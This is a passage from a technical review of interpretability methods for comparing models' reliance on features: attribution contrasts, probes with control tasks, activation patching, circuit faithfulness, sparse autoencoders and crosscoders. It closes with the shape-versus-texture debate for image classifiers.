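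The largest contrasts between the two networks came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a network's last convolutional layer, and TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a concept learned from example images. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to individual pixels, gave similar attributions for both networks. A researcher using it might have concluded that the scene network relied on objects almost as much as the object network did.

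Attribution methods that performed well within one model did not necessarily perform well between models. Yang and Kim also tested, on the scene network alone, whether a method gave the pasted object less attribution than the piece of scene it covered. Simple gradients were among the best methods on this test but showed little contrast between the two networks.

Yang and Kim also tried to vary reliance gradually. They trained ten scene networks with a dog pasted into every image of between one and ten of the scene classes. The more classes contain the dog, the less it reveals about the scene. TCAV and Grad-CAM tracked the fall in reliance most closely, but the fall was abrupt. Removing the dog from bamboo forest images lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points when up to six classes had contained it, and by at most 2 points when seven or more had. The experiment therefore shows that these methods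 can tell strong reliance from almost none, but gives little evidence of whether they can detect smaller differences.

The contrast score also has no correct value. A higher score counts as better, so a method that exaggerates the difference between two models would score higher than an accurate one. All the networks were ResNet-50s, so the benchmark doesn't test comparisons between sizes. To test these, researchers could train object and scene networks of several sizes on the same images, then check whether an attribution method gives the same contrast at sizes where removing the object reduces performance equally.

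## How is reliance on internal features compared across models?

Internal features are properties that a network represents in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. For example, a language model might represent whether a sentence is sarcastic, even though sarcasm is not one of its inputs. Two hospitals that both record age in years can directly compare how much their models rely on age, but two networks have no shared list of internal features or shared scale for measuring them.

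The fifth number in one network's activations has no relation to the fifth number in another's, and the two networks may have different numbers of activations. The scale of the activations is also arbitrary, because we can multiply one layer's output by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten without changing the network's answers.

### Probes and control tasks

Probes, which predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's activations, avoid both problems. Researchers choose the property, so they can look for the same one in any network, and each probe learns weights that suit the scale of that network's activations. But a powerful probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, even if the network represents the property poorly.

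*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this. Its control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

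They tested probes on two layers of ELMo, an early language model, and on an untrained network that received ELMo's word inputs.

| Probe and activations | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 0.90 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 0.90 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 0.85 |
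| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 0.63 |

The neural probe learns almost all the random tags, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high accuracy. Probes on layer 1 are more accurate than probes on layer 2 but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1, which is closer to the input, makes individual words easier to recognise, and that probes use this to guess parts of speech.

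The last column is one minus the ratio of the probe's error to its control error, a measure that *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses for regression tasks. By this measure, the two ELMo layers are equal. The choice between a difference and a ratio can change the conclusion, as it can with losses of performance.

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. If activations identify each word clearly, almost any probe can learn random tags easily. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test suggested otherwise.

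The probe's capacity also matters when networks differ in size. Hewitt and Liang cut their neural probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Even a linear probe gains capacity on a larger network. A linear probe for 45 parts of speech has about 35,000 weights with 768-dimensional activations and about 184,000 with 4,096-dimensional ones. Researchers should therefore run the control task on both networks.

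The control labels need the same prevalence as the real ones. If only 5% of examples have a property, a probe that always predicts "absent" is right 95% of the time. Its accuracy would be about 50% on control labels split evenly between the classes, so this useless probe would have a selectivity of 45 points. Hewitt and Liang avoid this by drawing random tags at the same frequencies as the real tags. But even with matched labels, selectivity in accuracy can't exceed about 5 points for this property, compared with 50 for a property that half the examples have. Selectivity in AUC has the same ceiling at any prevalence.

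*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses AUC to compare probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two language models of similar size. The probes predict whether activations from one point in a chain of reasoning will succeed when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could score well only by recognising the position. A control task therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. Average selectivity was 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. We would need to know how much these averages vary between retrained probes before interpreting such a small gap.

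The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that activations really encode a property. But encoding a property is different from using it, as the experiment that erased information from BERT showed.

### Patching activations

To test whether a model uses an internal feature, researchers can copy activations from one run into another and see how the output changes. Take the sentence "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which a language model should continue with "Anna". In a corrupted version, Eva gives the book, so neither Anna nor Tom is the obvious answer. Activation patching then has three steps:

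1. Run the model on the clean sentence and record the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom".
2. Do the same for the corrupted sentence.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but give one component the activation it had in the clean run.

The normalised score is

normalised score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

A component scores 0 if it restores none of the preference for "Anna" and 1 if it restores all of it.

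| | Corrupted | Patched | Clean | Raw effect | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 |

The raw effect is twice as large in model B, but the component restores a larger share of the preference in model A. Normalising, like converting attributions to shares, removes real differences in strength along with differences in confidence, so it's useful to report the clean and corrupted values too.

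Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when components oppose each other. Suppose one component adds 5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1, giving a clean value of 4 and a corrupted value of 0. Restoring only the first gives 5 / 4 = 1.25, and restoring only the second gives −0.25. Cutting these scores off at 0 and 1 would hide the opposition.

Like chance-corrected accuracy, the score becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) sets the denominator to 1 when it would be exactly zero, but this leaves very small denominators unchanged.

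The Mamba paper also takes the absolute value of the denominator, to handle sentences that the model gets wrong. For example, suppose the corrupted value is 0, the clean value is −2 and patching gives −3. The ordinary score is 1.5, so a component would get a high score for making the model more wrong. With the absolute value, the score is −1.5. However, patching that exactly restores the clean run now scores −1 instead of 1. The adjustment changes the score from a measure of how well patching reproduces the model's own behaviour to a measure of movement towards the right answer.

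Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction by copying corrupted activations into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring clean activations tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting them tests whether it is necessary. If a model has two components that can each produce the full preference alone, restoring either one brings back the full preference, but corrupting either one has no effect. A model with such a backup could therefore look as reliant on a component as a model without one when researchers restore activations, but not reliant at all when they corrupt them.

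A score of 1 can also mean different things. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, 1 means that patching completely removed a preference. If we corrupt a clean run and use the formula above, complete removal gives 0.

The output measure matters for the same reasons as for Shapley values. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) looked for the components that GPT-2 XL uses to recall facts. The relative effect of patching at the last token (word or word fragment) of the subject was 4.33 when measured in probability but 1.22 when measured in logit difference.

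### What should replace an activation?

Researchers often remove an activation instead of copying it from a particular run. They may set it to zero, replace it with its average over many inputs, or resample it by taking its value from another input. Averaging and resampling remove only the information that varies between inputs, while setting the activation to zero also removes whatever is constant.

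Setting a component's output to zero to measure reliance on it can distort a comparison between models. Suppose the output is s in one model and 10 + s in another, where s varies around zero and carries the useful information. The second model subtracts the 10 in the next layer, so both models behave identically. Setting the output to zero removes s in both models, but in the second it also shifts the next layer's input by 10, which may badly disrupt the model. Replacing the output with its average removes only s in both.

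*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how such choices affect claims about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly performs a particular task. Researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it and measuring how much of the full model's logit difference remains. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, no two of which used exactly the same method.

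Their main example was a circuit in GPT-2 for the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The original study had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues retested the same circuit and changed one choice at a time:

- Removing individual connections instead of whole components gave higher scores, with a median well over 100% when they kept the original restriction to particular word positions.
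- Resampling gave lower scores than averaging.
- Removing activations at every word position also lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more sentences to calculate the replacement values raised them.

Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

The result also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's average gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Some sentences in the GPT-2 test had percentages in the tens of thousands, so an average of percentages could depend mostly on a few sentences where the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

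Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny network with a known program, which calculates the share of characters so far that are x's. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the program, but resampling it changes nothing, so it belongs in the circuit only under the first method. They conclude that the removal method partly defines the task. Resampling from the same inputs is usually better than setting to zero for comparing two models' reliance on a feature, because it leaves out computation unrelated to the feature.

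### One benchmark for several models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study the inside of language models, standardised the tasks, inputs and scores across models from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. Their circuit score resembles chance-corrected accuracy:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything removed) / (full model − everything removed).

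They calculate this for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of a model's connections, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of size. They then summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The area under the curve is larger when circuits include components that improve performance. The area between the curve and 1, called the circuit-model distance, is smaller when circuits more closely reproduce the model's behaviour, good or bad, and 0 is the best score.

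The table gives the distances for the name-completion task. Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching, and the version in the last row averages over several steps to make the approximation more accurate.

| Method for finding circuits | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
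| Attribution patching with several steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

With the simpler method of finding a circuit, Qwen seems to spread the task over many more connections than GPT-2 does. This difference disappears with the more accurate method, so it came from the simpler method rather than from Qwen itself.

The benchmark is meant to compare methods, and its distances are less useful for comparing models. If one model's circuit becomes perfect at 0.5% of the connections and another's at 5%, their distances are about 0.005 and 0.05, a small gap for a tenfold difference in circuit size. The percentages also refer to different totals, because a larger model has more connections.

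Models don't share a common list of features, so another part of the benchmark defines a feature by its role. When answering a multiple-choice question, for example, a model might first work out the position of the right answer and then look up its letter. Researchers find activations that seem to hold the position, replace them with their values from a question where the right answer is in a different position, and check whether the model now gives the letter at that position. They can run this test on any model, whatever its width.

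The best method found similar support for an answer-position feature in three models. Averaged over layers, the prediction was right 77% of the time for Gemma and Llama and 78% for Qwen. For a feature that records whether an addition requires carrying a one, the averages were 54% for Llama and 31% for Gemma, which was no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues attribute this difference to tokenization, since only Llama treats a multi-digit number as a single token.

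These tests exclude every example the model gets wrong, so two models with different accuracy are tested on different examples. A fairer comparison would use only examples that both models get right.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use patching to test a feature once they have located it. They can use sparse autoencoders to look for features without specifying them in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and expresses each set of activations as a sum of just a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed decoder vector that gives its direction and an activation that varies between inputs.

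The latents depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have one latent for dogs, while a larger one may split it into latents for different breeds. If there are ten equally common breeds, each new latent is active on only a tenth as many inputs, so removing one has much less effect on average. The network hasn't changed, and the total effect of removing all ten may be the same as before. As with correlated inputs, it makes more sense to compare groups of latents than individual ones.

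The activation of a latent also has no natural scale. An activation of 10 with a decoder vector of length 1 makes the same contribution as an activation of 5 with a vector of length 2. Researchers should therefore multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector before comparing latents.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder latents make better inputs for probes than raw activations. They used 113 two-class datasets, did most of the work on Gemma 2 9B, and replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the classes.

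Researchers compared two toolkits. One contained five ordinary kinds of probe trained on raw activations, and the other also included sparse-autoencoder probes. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best probe from each toolkit, then compared their AUCs on test data. With balanced classes and plenty of data, they chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these probes slightly lowered the average AUC.

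Kantamneni and colleagues expected sparse-autoencoder latents to help probes more when the data were difficult, so they varied the share of positives from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, using the same share in the training and test sets. The sparse-autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any class balance, and they did no better with scarce data or wrong labels. Dictionary size made little difference, perhaps because a probe with many latents can recombine a feature that a larger dictionary has split.

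Ranking latents by the difference in their average activation between positives and negatives favours those with large activations, even if they separate the classes poorly. A latent that activates at 50 on 20% of positives and 10% of negatives has a difference of 5. It would rank above a latent that activates at 3 on every positive and no negatives, which separates the classes perfectly but has a difference of 3. This would matter most for probes with few latents. Dividing each latent's activations by their standard deviation would help.

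Researchers' labels for latents can also mislead. One latent in Gemma identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. If another model had a latent for living rooms in any language, the two latents could share a label but represent different features. Mueller and colleagues also found that sparse-autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons at isolating features with a known role.

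### Matching features with crosscoders

Even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network may learn different dictionaries, so matching latents between networks is difficult. A crosscoder avoids this step by learning one dictionary for both. It reads the two networks' activations on the same text and gives each latent a single activation, but it has a separate decoder vector for each network:

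a network's activations ≈ the sum over latents of (shared activation × that network's decoder vector) + a constant.

A latent that contributes to both networks should have two decoder vectors of substantial length, but if only one network has the feature, the other network's vector should shrink towards zero.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied this to Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chat assistant. They measured where each latent belongs by

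relative length = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger length).

A value of 0 means only the base model has the latent, 0.5 means the lengths are equal, and 1 means only the chat model has it. The original kind of crosscoder found 3,176 latents that appeared to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also present in the base model.

The error comes from the L1 penalty, which keeps the number of active latents small. It adds up each latent's activation multiplied by the lengths of its decoder vectors, and it can produce misleading results in two ways.

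Suppose a feature contributes 3 to the chat model's activations and 1 to the base model's. If the crosscoder minimises the squared error plus twice the size of each estimated contribution, its estimates will be 2 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. This shrinkage makes the feature appear to be absent from the base model, even though it is a third as strong there as in the chat model.

The crosscoder may also represent a shared feature with two latents, one for each model, which is called **decoupling**. If both decoder vectors have length 1, one shared latent with an activation of 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate latents add the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one.

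Minder and colleagues detect these errors with latent scaling. They take a latent's contribution to the chat model and find the multiplier β that makes it fit the base model's activations as closely as possible. They do the same for the chat model's own activations and divide:

ν = β for the base model / β for the chat model.

A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the learned contribution is 2, so β is 0.5 for the base model and 1.5 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.33, which recovers the feature's true relative strength. To find out which error occurred, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, which shows shrinkage, and on the part that it did reconstruct, which shows decoupling.

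They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text. Two separate latents take up two of those places instead of one, so training favours a single shared latent. BatchTopK also has no penalty that pushes the decoder vectors towards zero. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the latent-scaling test.

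Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They added the chat model's version of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative length and split them in half. Near the start of a response, the half with higher relative lengths closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. For the original crosscoder, the half with higher relative lengths did no better than the other, but ranking by latent scaling did find the influential latents.

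The BatchTopK crosscoder still missed much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap, while adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The method also doesn't show whether chat training created a feature or only changed when an existing one is active. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which uses crosscoders to follow features through training, warns against treating crosscoder features as the network's true features.

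### Models of different sizes

Minder and colleagues compared two versions of one model, whose activations have the same width. The chat model's activations were still larger overall, which pushed the relative lengths of shared latents above 0.5. Differences in scale are likely to be greater between models of different sizes.

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses crosscoders to study a method for training one language model with feedback from another. For each feature, it divides the length of each model's decoder vector by the square root of that model's width, then calculates each model's share of the combined scaled length. For example, if a feature's decoder vector has length 1.6 in a model of width 1,024 and length 3.2 in a model of width 4,096, the uncorrected shares are 33% and 67%. After division by 32 and 64, both lengths are 0.05, and each model's share is 50%.

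This correction assumes that individual activations are about the same size in both models. If activations in the wider model were twice as large, the length there would be 6.4 and its corrected share would be 67%, even if both models used the feature in the same way. Dividing each model's activations by their typical overall size before training the crosscoder would correct for differences in both width and scale.

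However, the typical size can be misleading when a few activations are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies networks like this. Suppose 100 ordinary activations each have a standard deviation of 1, so their typical overall size is 10. Adding one activation with a standard deviation of 100 raises this to about 100. Dividing by the new size makes every ordinary feature look a tenth as large, although the network may use those features as before. The paper compares crosscoders with one output scale to crosscoders with separate scales. It also trains each crosscoder from three random starting points and checks how many latents reappear, which is a useful baseline for judging how well features match between models.

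Frequent features can also dominate a comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares texts by their active latents. A few latents that are active almost everywhere accounted for 56% to 91% of the similarity between texts. Giving rare latents more weight reduced that share to at most 6%. Two models' overall patterns of feature use could likewise look alike because of a few features that are active almost everywhere.

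Other studies build some of the matching into the crosscoder. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary networks with networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. It treats some latents as shared and gives each of them the same decoder vector in both networks. The vectors therefore have equal lengths by design, which isn't evidence that the networks depend on those latents equally. Scores from different studies may run in opposite directions. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a value near 1 marks a feature specific to the base model, but in the work of Minder and colleagues it marks a chat-only latent.

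None of these length-based scores measures whether later layers use a feature. Researchers could compare a small and a large model's reliance on a feature by removing its contribution from each model on the same inputs. They would then divide the resulting change in each model's logit difference by the gap between that model's logit differences on clean and corrupted inputs.

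## Do image classifiers rely more on shape or on texture, and why do the answers differ?

Between 2018 and 2026, researchers concluded first that standard image classifiers rely mainly on texture, then that they rely mainly on shape, and then that they rely more on texture than on shape. The studies tested similar networks on similar photographs, and differed mainly in how they altered the images and how they turned the results into a score.

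Most of the networks in this dispute are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image by sliding small filters over it. Researchers usually train them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and four CNNs on images whose shape and texture belong to different categories. They made the images with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. For example, it can give a cat the skin of an elephant. They produced 1,280 images from 16 categories and calculated

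shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture).

Here n_shape is the number of images assigned to the shape's category, and n_texture is the number assigned to the texture's category. Other answers are not counted. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four CNNs ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tested CNNs on silhouettes and line drawings, where they did much worse than people. But these images look unlike the CNNs' training photographs, so unfamiliarity could explain the low accuracy. The cue-conflict images were meant to look more natural.

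Changing the training images can reduce a CNN's texture bias. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs redrawn in the style of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a shape bias of 62.2% without style transfer by adding blur, noise and colour distortion to the training images and cropping them less severely. They also trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, which suggests that the bias comes mostly from the training data.

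### What the ratio leaves out

Hermann and colleagues also reported how often each network chose the shape category and how often it chose the texture category.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Chose shape | Chose texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% |
| With rotated images | 10.8% | 45.1% | 19.4% |
| With edge-filtered images | 12.8% | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| With blur, noise, colour distortion, larger crops and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% |

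The standard network chose neither the shape category nor the texture category for 39.9% of the images, and the shape bias ignores these images. Training with rotated images made the network worse at recognising both cues but left the shape bias almost unchanged. Edge filtering raised the shape bias by 5.3 points, mainly because the network recognised fewer textures. If only the shape answers had changed, the shape bias would have risen to just 20.9%.

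*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Like a feature's share of total attribution, the ratio measures how a response is divided but not how strong it is.

The ratio also depends on how recognisable the two cues are. When Kim and colleagues tested this with the original images, people named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. People's shape bias of 95.9% may therefore partly reflect their difficulty identifying the textures.

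Burgert and colleagues raise three further objections. The texture often includes colour and pieces of the original object's outline, so it isn't purely texture. It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the image than the shape does. Finally, people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

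Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary photographs. They used 50 images from each of 16 categories and tested 20 people and 12 networks. They suppressed global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape, the contours of an object's parts. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

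The table gives the retained accuracy for people and four of the networks.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

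The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training considerably reduced the reliance on local shape. CLIP, trained on pairs of images and captions, came closest to people.

However, the result depends on which kind of shape we compare with texture. Of the 12 networks, all except EfficientNet lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed than when global shape was suppressed. This is compatible with the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that texture matters more than *global* shape. The disagreement is mainly about local shape, which style transfer often carries over along with the texture.

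Other evidence for the texture hypothesis has the same ambiguity. Geirhos and colleagues cite BagNet-33, which can only use 33-pixel-wide pieces of an image. Its top five guesses include the right ImageNet class 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small pieces therefore carry a lot of information about the class, but a piece that size can contain an eye or a wheel as well as fur or metal.

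#### Does shuffling measure reliance on shape?

Shuffling the pieces also creates artificial edges where they meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only these edges onto the unshuffled image. They used an 8 × 8 grid for the strongest version of the test.

| Network | Accuracy retained with grid edges only | Accuracy retained after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.54 | 0.07 |
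| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the edges alone don't explain the results, because shuffling reduced performance more in every case. But the edges alone still caused a loss about half as large as shuffling did for the standard ResNet-50, and about two-thirds as large for the modern one. The modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, appear equally reliant on local shape when tested by shuffling, yet the edges alone reduced the ResNet-50's performance far more. The copied edges also interrupt some real contours, so this control can't fully separate the two effects.

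The scoring rule also affects the scores. In the main experiment, an answer counted as correct only if its probability was above 0.5, so a network could lose accuracy just by becoming less confident. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable class instead, the standard ResNet-50's score rose from 0.28 to 0.36 under local-shape suppression and from 0.80 to 0.84 under texture suppression. The score was still lower under local-shape suppression.

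The 16 categories probably make texture look less important than it is in ImageNet as a whole, because a network can confuse two breeds of dog and still get "dog" right. When Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 classes, its average retained accuracy was only 0.62 under texture suppression and 0.24 under local-shape suppression. 88% of classes depended more on local shape than on texture. The test images also differed, since the researchers had mostly chosen photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence for the 16-category experiment.

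### Natural, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then compared ResNet-50s on natural photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images, using five datasets from each domain. They used chance-corrected accuracy because the datasets had different numbers of classes.

Networks that classified natural photographs relied most on local shape. Those that classified medical images were more sensitive to the loss of colour, except on a dataset of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Those that classified satellite and aerial images were hurt most by suppressing texture, perhaps because fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above. So whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture may depend on the type of image, even for one architecture.

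Pretraining accounts for some of the differences between results. When texture or colour was suppressed, satellite-image networks first trained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less accuracy than those trained from scratch. But pretraining doesn't explain the whole pattern, because natural-image networks relied most on local shape with or without it.

The weaker classifiers' scores warrant some caution because correcting for chance magnifies small changes in their accuracy. Losing five points of accuracy would remove about a quarter of the chest X-ray network's advantage over chance, but only about 5% of the most accurate aerial network's.

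The correction also sets chance accuracy at one divided by the number of classes, which is too low a baseline for overall accuracy when the classes differ in size. This may affect the results on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images on which the network's overall accuracy was 0.79 but its average accuracy across classes was 0.54.

### Giving shape and texture separate scores

Kim and colleagues also compared shape with texture, but they used new images and a new score. Each of the 6,000 images in their dataset, REFINED-BIAS, shows only one cue. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and appear as white outlines on black. Another ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries, and appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

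For each image, the score takes the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its labels:

sensitivity = average of (1 / rank of the correct label).

If a network ranks the correct label first, second, fourth and hundredth on four images, its sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.44. Shape and texture get separate sensitivities, so a network that is weak on both no longer looks like one that is strong on both.

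The original test considered only its 16 categories, which can change a network's answer. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, its answer becomes "cat" because "rabbit" is not one of the 16. On the original images, the CNNs recognised an average of 4% of shapes and 21% of textures when all labels counted, compared with 20% and 30% when only the 16 categories did.

A longer list of labels also lowers the average score from random ranking, from about 0.21 with 16 labels to less than 0.01 with 1,000. However, falling from first place to second lowers the score by 0.50, slightly more than falling from second to hundredth. A network that confuses two similar classes can lose half its score even if it still recognises the cue well.

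#### What the separate scores show

The table compares the new sensitivities with the original shape bias. The fourth column is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape share | Original shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
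| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.30 |

BagNet-9, which can only use image patches 9 pixels wide, is almost insensitive to shape on both tests. The standard ResNet-50 is equally sensitive to shape and texture on the new images, but the original ratio shows a strong texture bias.

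The shape share is still misleading on the new images. Contrastive training, which teaches a network to give similar activations to altered versions of the same image, produces a higher shape share than modern training, but the network with modern training recognises both shapes and textures much better.

The two tests' results differ most for adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to fool the network. The strongest version of this training more than triples ResNet-50's shape bias on the original images but lowers both sensitivities on the new ones. Kim and colleagues treat the original result as an error because they assumed that adversarial training would not affect the preference for shape. Both results could be right, since a network may classify by shape when the cues conflict and still be poor at recognising a bare outline.

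Kim and colleagues validated their dataset by checking whether several kinds of training had the expected effects. The results matched all five expectations, but they depended on the choice of categories. With less distinctive categories, the expected increases in shape preference were no longer statistically significant. The dataset also uses different categories for shape and texture, so a network that is bad at recognizing hourglasses will seem less sensitive to shape.

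CNNs with a larger receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one unit, were more sensitive to shape (correlation 0.94) and less sensitive to texture. These networks also differ in depth and design, so the correlation doesn't prove that the receptive field is responsible. Vision transformers, which relate each patch of an image to other patches, did better at shape when their design combined local details with the wider scene, as CMT-B's does.

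Larger networks were not always more sensitive to shape. Shape sensitivity rose from 0.57 in an 18-layer ResNet to 0.64 in a 152-layer one, but fell from 0.75 in a small vision transformer to 0.72 in a larger one. Every network tested from OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families trained on very large image collections, had a significant preference for shape. Within each family, more accurate networks tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

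Kim and colleagues tested ResNets under quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. As they reduced the precision from 32 bits to 2, separate scores for shape and texture showed that the networks got worse at recognising both. The original shape bias still increased, which on its own would have suggested that the networks had learned to rely more on shape.

#### Being able to use a cue and needing it

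Burgert and Kim appear to have tested ResNet-50s trained with the same modern recipe. In the suppression test, this recipe raised retained accuracy from 0.28 to 0.62 when local shape was suppressed, so the network relied less on local shape. In the REFINED-BIAS test, it raised shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83, which seems to mean that the network relied more on shape.

The two results are compatible because the suppression test measures how much a network needs a cue when the others are present, while REFINED-BIAS measures how well it can use that cue alone. A network that learns to recognise objects from either shape or texture will improve on both tests. The same distinction arises in activation patching, where restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results.

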